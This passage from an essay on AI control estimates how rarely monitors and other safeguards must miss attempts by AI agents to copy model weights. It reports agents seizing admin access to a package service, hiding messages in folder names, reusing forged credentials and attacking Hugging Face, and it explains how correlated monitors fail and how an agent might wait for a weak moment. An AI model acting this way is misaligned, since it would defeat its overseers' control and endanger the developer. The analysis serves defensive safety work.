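| Share of caught attempts that reviewers wrongly clear | Miss rate needed for a 1% chance of loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | About 1 in 110 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| 90% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 95% | About 1 in 2,000 |

The requirement on the safeguard barely changes if reviewers wrongly clear one real attempt in ten, but if they clear nearly everything, it is about as strict as it would be with no audit. OpenAI's responders made this kind of mistake on 27 June, when they let the agents' run continue.

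After a developer fixes the flaw an agent used, the agent may still find another. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over its package service. It then removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. The day after the tests resumed, agents were exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service. They also built a new message board, this time by writing messages into folder names.

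Later attempts can also be easier. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing keys and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in the service's storage. The later agents used these to regain administrator access. A halt therefore has to cover every model with similar access, and the developer has to clean up whatever the caught agents left behind.

A halt helps only if it comes before the next attempt. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If 700 agents independently tried to copy the weights at the same moment, catching one would not prevent the other 699 attempts. The safeguard would then need a miss rate of about 1 in 70,000 to keep the chance of losing the weights at 1%.

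### Adding more checks

A developer can also reduce the miss rate by adding checks. If three independent checks each miss 10% of attempts, and any one of them can block a transfer, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A fourth such check would lower this to 1 in 10,000, well within the stricter limit of 1 in 2,000.

But if one shared blind spot accounts for all the checks' misses, together they still miss 10%, no matter how many there are. Suppose instead that only 1% of attempts fall into a blind spot that all three checks share, and the rest of their misses are independent. Each check still misses 10% on its own, but together they miss about 1.07%, more than ten times as much as fully independent checks would. Adding more checks with the same blind spot can't bring the rate below 1%.

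Copies of one model are an obvious example of checks that fail together, because they have the same weights. Asking a model the same question many times removes some of the randomness in its answers but not the mistakes it tends to make. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this for rough numerical estimates. Once a model's average error on a question was subtracted, its repeated answers had almost no correlation with each other, so averaging them could remove the remaining noise. Averaging could not remove the average error itself, which other models tended to share. Across 105 pairs of models, the correlation between their average errors was 0.83, or 0.6 to 0.7 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models.

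Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models. On a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar mistakes, which the study of numerical estimates did not find. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for a developer to find monitors that are both accurate and different from each other.

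Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Something similar could happen if a developer uses related models for an agent and its monitor. If the agent misreads a user's request as permission to upload a file, the monitor may misread it in the same way.

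*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. For people, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research it cites. If two checks each missed 10% of thefts and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, about 7.9% of thefts would get past both. That share would be 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2 and 1% with no correlation. Forecasting errors aren't the same as missed thefts, so these figures only illustrate how much correlation between checks could matter.

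The most relevant evidence may come from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But a safeguard in which any check can block a transfer doesn't depend on a majority, so the useful figure is the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly, which was 98.4%. All 15 models failed on the other 1.6%. If each model had got half of the questions wrong and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed together on only about 0.003%. Some of the 1.6% may be questions with a faulty answer key, but a shared failure rate that high would be 32 times a limit of 1 in 2,000.

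Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A hardware cap on outgoing data or a rule that looks for a recorded approval is unlikely to miss the same things as a language model. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend that monitoring use different techniques from training, because monitoring is meant to catch the failures that training didn't remove.

Different mechanisms can still share a weakness. An agent that gained administrator access to the system that configures both the cap and the approval rule could get past both. Before July, many of OpenAI's research jobs connected to the same package service with the same login, and a flaw in the service let agents turn that login into administrator access. OpenAI has concluded that it needs overlapping, independent controls to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage, and that it should assume agents may attack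 the controls too.

### How many trials it takes

A developer can estimate a miss rate by staging attempts to copy the weights and counting how many the safeguard misses. If it misses none, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the true rate, which is 3 divided by the number of trials at 95% confidence.

The rule is based on how high the miss rate could be before a perfect result became very unlikely. With a miss rate of q, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. So 300 trials without a miss support a rate below 1%, and about 6,000 support a rate below 1 in 2,000. After even one miss, the developer needs considerably more trials to support the same rate.

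| Miss rate to support with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 2,000 | About 5,990 | About 9,490 |

A safeguard that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. If its true miss rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 trials without a miss. It would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 8,700 to have an even chance of passing.

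Published tests are often far smaller than this. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compares monitors on 72 records of AI agents at work, 38 of which contained violations. Even a monitor that caught all 38 could have a true miss rate of about 7.6%. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor for a simulated self-driving car that caught 29 of 31 failures, a miss rate of about 6%. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

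The rule of three also assumes that the developer chose the number of trials in advance. Suppose it runs 300 trials, adjusts the monitor if there is a miss, and repeats this until a set has no misses. If the adjustments leave the true miss rate at 1%, each set has about a 5% chance of having no misses. The chance of getting at least one such set within 20 sets is about 63%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves a related version of this problem. Its method estimates an upper limit on the chance that an AI system's next session will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. But the basic guarantee assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. The method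 can adjust for some differences between the two, but if an agent waits for an unusually good opportunity, its behavior in tests isn't a random sample of its behavior in real use.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also argues that test cases must reflect real conditions in proportion to how often they occur. Nobody knows those proportions for attempts to copy weights. A developer could easily have a model write 6,000 staged attempts, but if they were all variations on 20 methods, the safeguard might catch every variation of a given method or miss them all. The test would then be closer to 20 trials than 6,000, and catching every attempt would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 14%.

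The agent in a real attempt may also be more capable than the one in the tests. METR ran experiments in which one model pursued a second task alongside its assigned one and another model reviewed its actions. The reviewer's accuracy in detecting the second task depended on the relative strength of the two models. A miss rate measured on last year's agent may therefore underestimate the rate for this year's.

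*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Every test result gets an expiry date and a record of exactly which set-up it applies to. A change to the model, its tools or its permissions would then invalidate only the results that depended on what changed. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has shown the method leads to better decisions. But the basic idea is sound, because a developer that gives its agents a new model every few months can't keep relying on 6,000 trials from the old one.

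The trials also have to cover every step between the alarm and the response. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence if the employees noticed only obvious cases. If a monitor flags 95% of attacks, a filter keeps 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive, the whole process misses 23% of attacks.

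Months without an incident can't replace these tests, because it's possible that no agent has tried to get past the safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might decide it couldn't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months. It thinks this is very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it would expect to have seen clumsier failures first.

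### Safety systems in industry

Factories and chemical plants have long used safety systems that rarely have to act. An emergency valve may sit unused for years and then have to close the first time the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, sorts them into four safety integrity levels by how likely they are to fail when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed |
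|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers choose a level by estimating how often an accident would happen without the safety system and dividing that by how often they can tolerate it. In the earlier example, 20 losses a year divided by a tolerable 0.01 a year is 2,000, so the safeguard must fail no more than 1 time in 2,000, which is within level 3. The limit of 1 failure in 100 for a system that halts after the first catch is on the border between levels 1 and 2. A classifier that misses 17% of attempts wouldn't qualify for any level.

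The comparison is only approximate, because these bands apply to systems that have to act about once a year at most. For systems that act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Still, a target of 1 in 2,000 is demanding but not absurd, since engineers design machinery to similar figures.

The analogy breaks down mainly because an agent, unlike pressure, may look for the safeguard that isn't working. If one barrier stops it, it may try another, and it may choose the moment when a safeguard is weakest. The third edition of the standard, from the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), contains no binding requirements on malicious action beyond the initial analysis of hazards and risks. It refers readers to separate security standards. The second edition is still current, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's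 *Standards Development*.

Engineers also have better evidence about valves than developers have about monitors. A manufacturer can collect failure records for thousands of identical valves over many years, and a plant can test its own valve by closing it. Many valve failures come from wear, which affects two valves at different times, so a second valve may still work when the first fails. Software doesn't wear out, but every copy has the same mistakes, so a second copy gives no protection against an input that triggers one of them.

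Shah and colleagues think that standard safety engineering works well when there is no adversary, such as when an AI causes harm without realising it. The industrial comparison therefore fits an agent that carelessly sends a weights file to the wrong address much better than one that hides what it is doing. An agent that openly looks for a way past an obstacle is somewhere in between, because it will keep trying other routes even though it may not be trying to defeat the safeguard in particular.

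### Whether the calculation is worth doing

All these budgets depend on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. With one attempt a year, a developer that accepts a 1% risk needs a miss rate of 1 in 100. With a thousand attempts, it needs 1 in 100,000 if work resumes after each catch. If the chance of any attempt were only 1%, it could meet its target with no safeguard. Because the answer varies this much, the calculation can seem more precise than it is. A developer might spend months lowering a monitor's miss rate from 2% to 1% because it can measure that rate.

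On this view, physical limits and better-aligned models deserve more of the effort. A properly enforced cap on outgoing data works the same way on the thousandth attempt as on the first. Shah and colleagues treat training an aligned model as the first line of defence, and monitoring and access controls as the second, in case training fails. Reducing the number of attempts can also take surprisingly little effort. In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI found that agents taking the hacking test could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when OpenAI used the software and instructions from its public products. A hundredfold reduction from 20 attempts a year would leave one every five years on average, and the developer could then miss about 1 attempt in 20.

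This is a good argument about where to spend effort, but it relies on the same calculation. A hundredfold reduction in attempts is so valuable because the chance of loss is roughly the number of attempts times the miss rate. Anthropic divides the risk in a similar way, into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that it succeeds, but it rates the overall result in words such as "very low". Verbal ratings can't be multiplied, so nobody can use them to check whether the product is small enough.

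Uncertainty about the number of attempts is also a reason to halt after the first catch. If the developer stops everything in time, the chance of loss is no more than q, whether the agents would have made 20 attempts or 20,000. The developer also doesn't need to know the number to conclude that a safeguard that misses 17% of attempts is inadequate for a 1% budget if even one attempt is likely.

Developers can't avoid the problem of proof by relying on alignment instead, because the rule of three also applies to tests of a model's behaviour. If a model makes no attempt to copy its weights in 6,000 realistic test runs, the result supports a rate of attempts below 1 in 2,000. A developer that then runs the model a million times a year could still face up to 500 attempts. Better alignment probably makes the true number much lower, but tests of that size can't confirm this, so the developer still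 needs to know what its safeguards would do on the first attempt.
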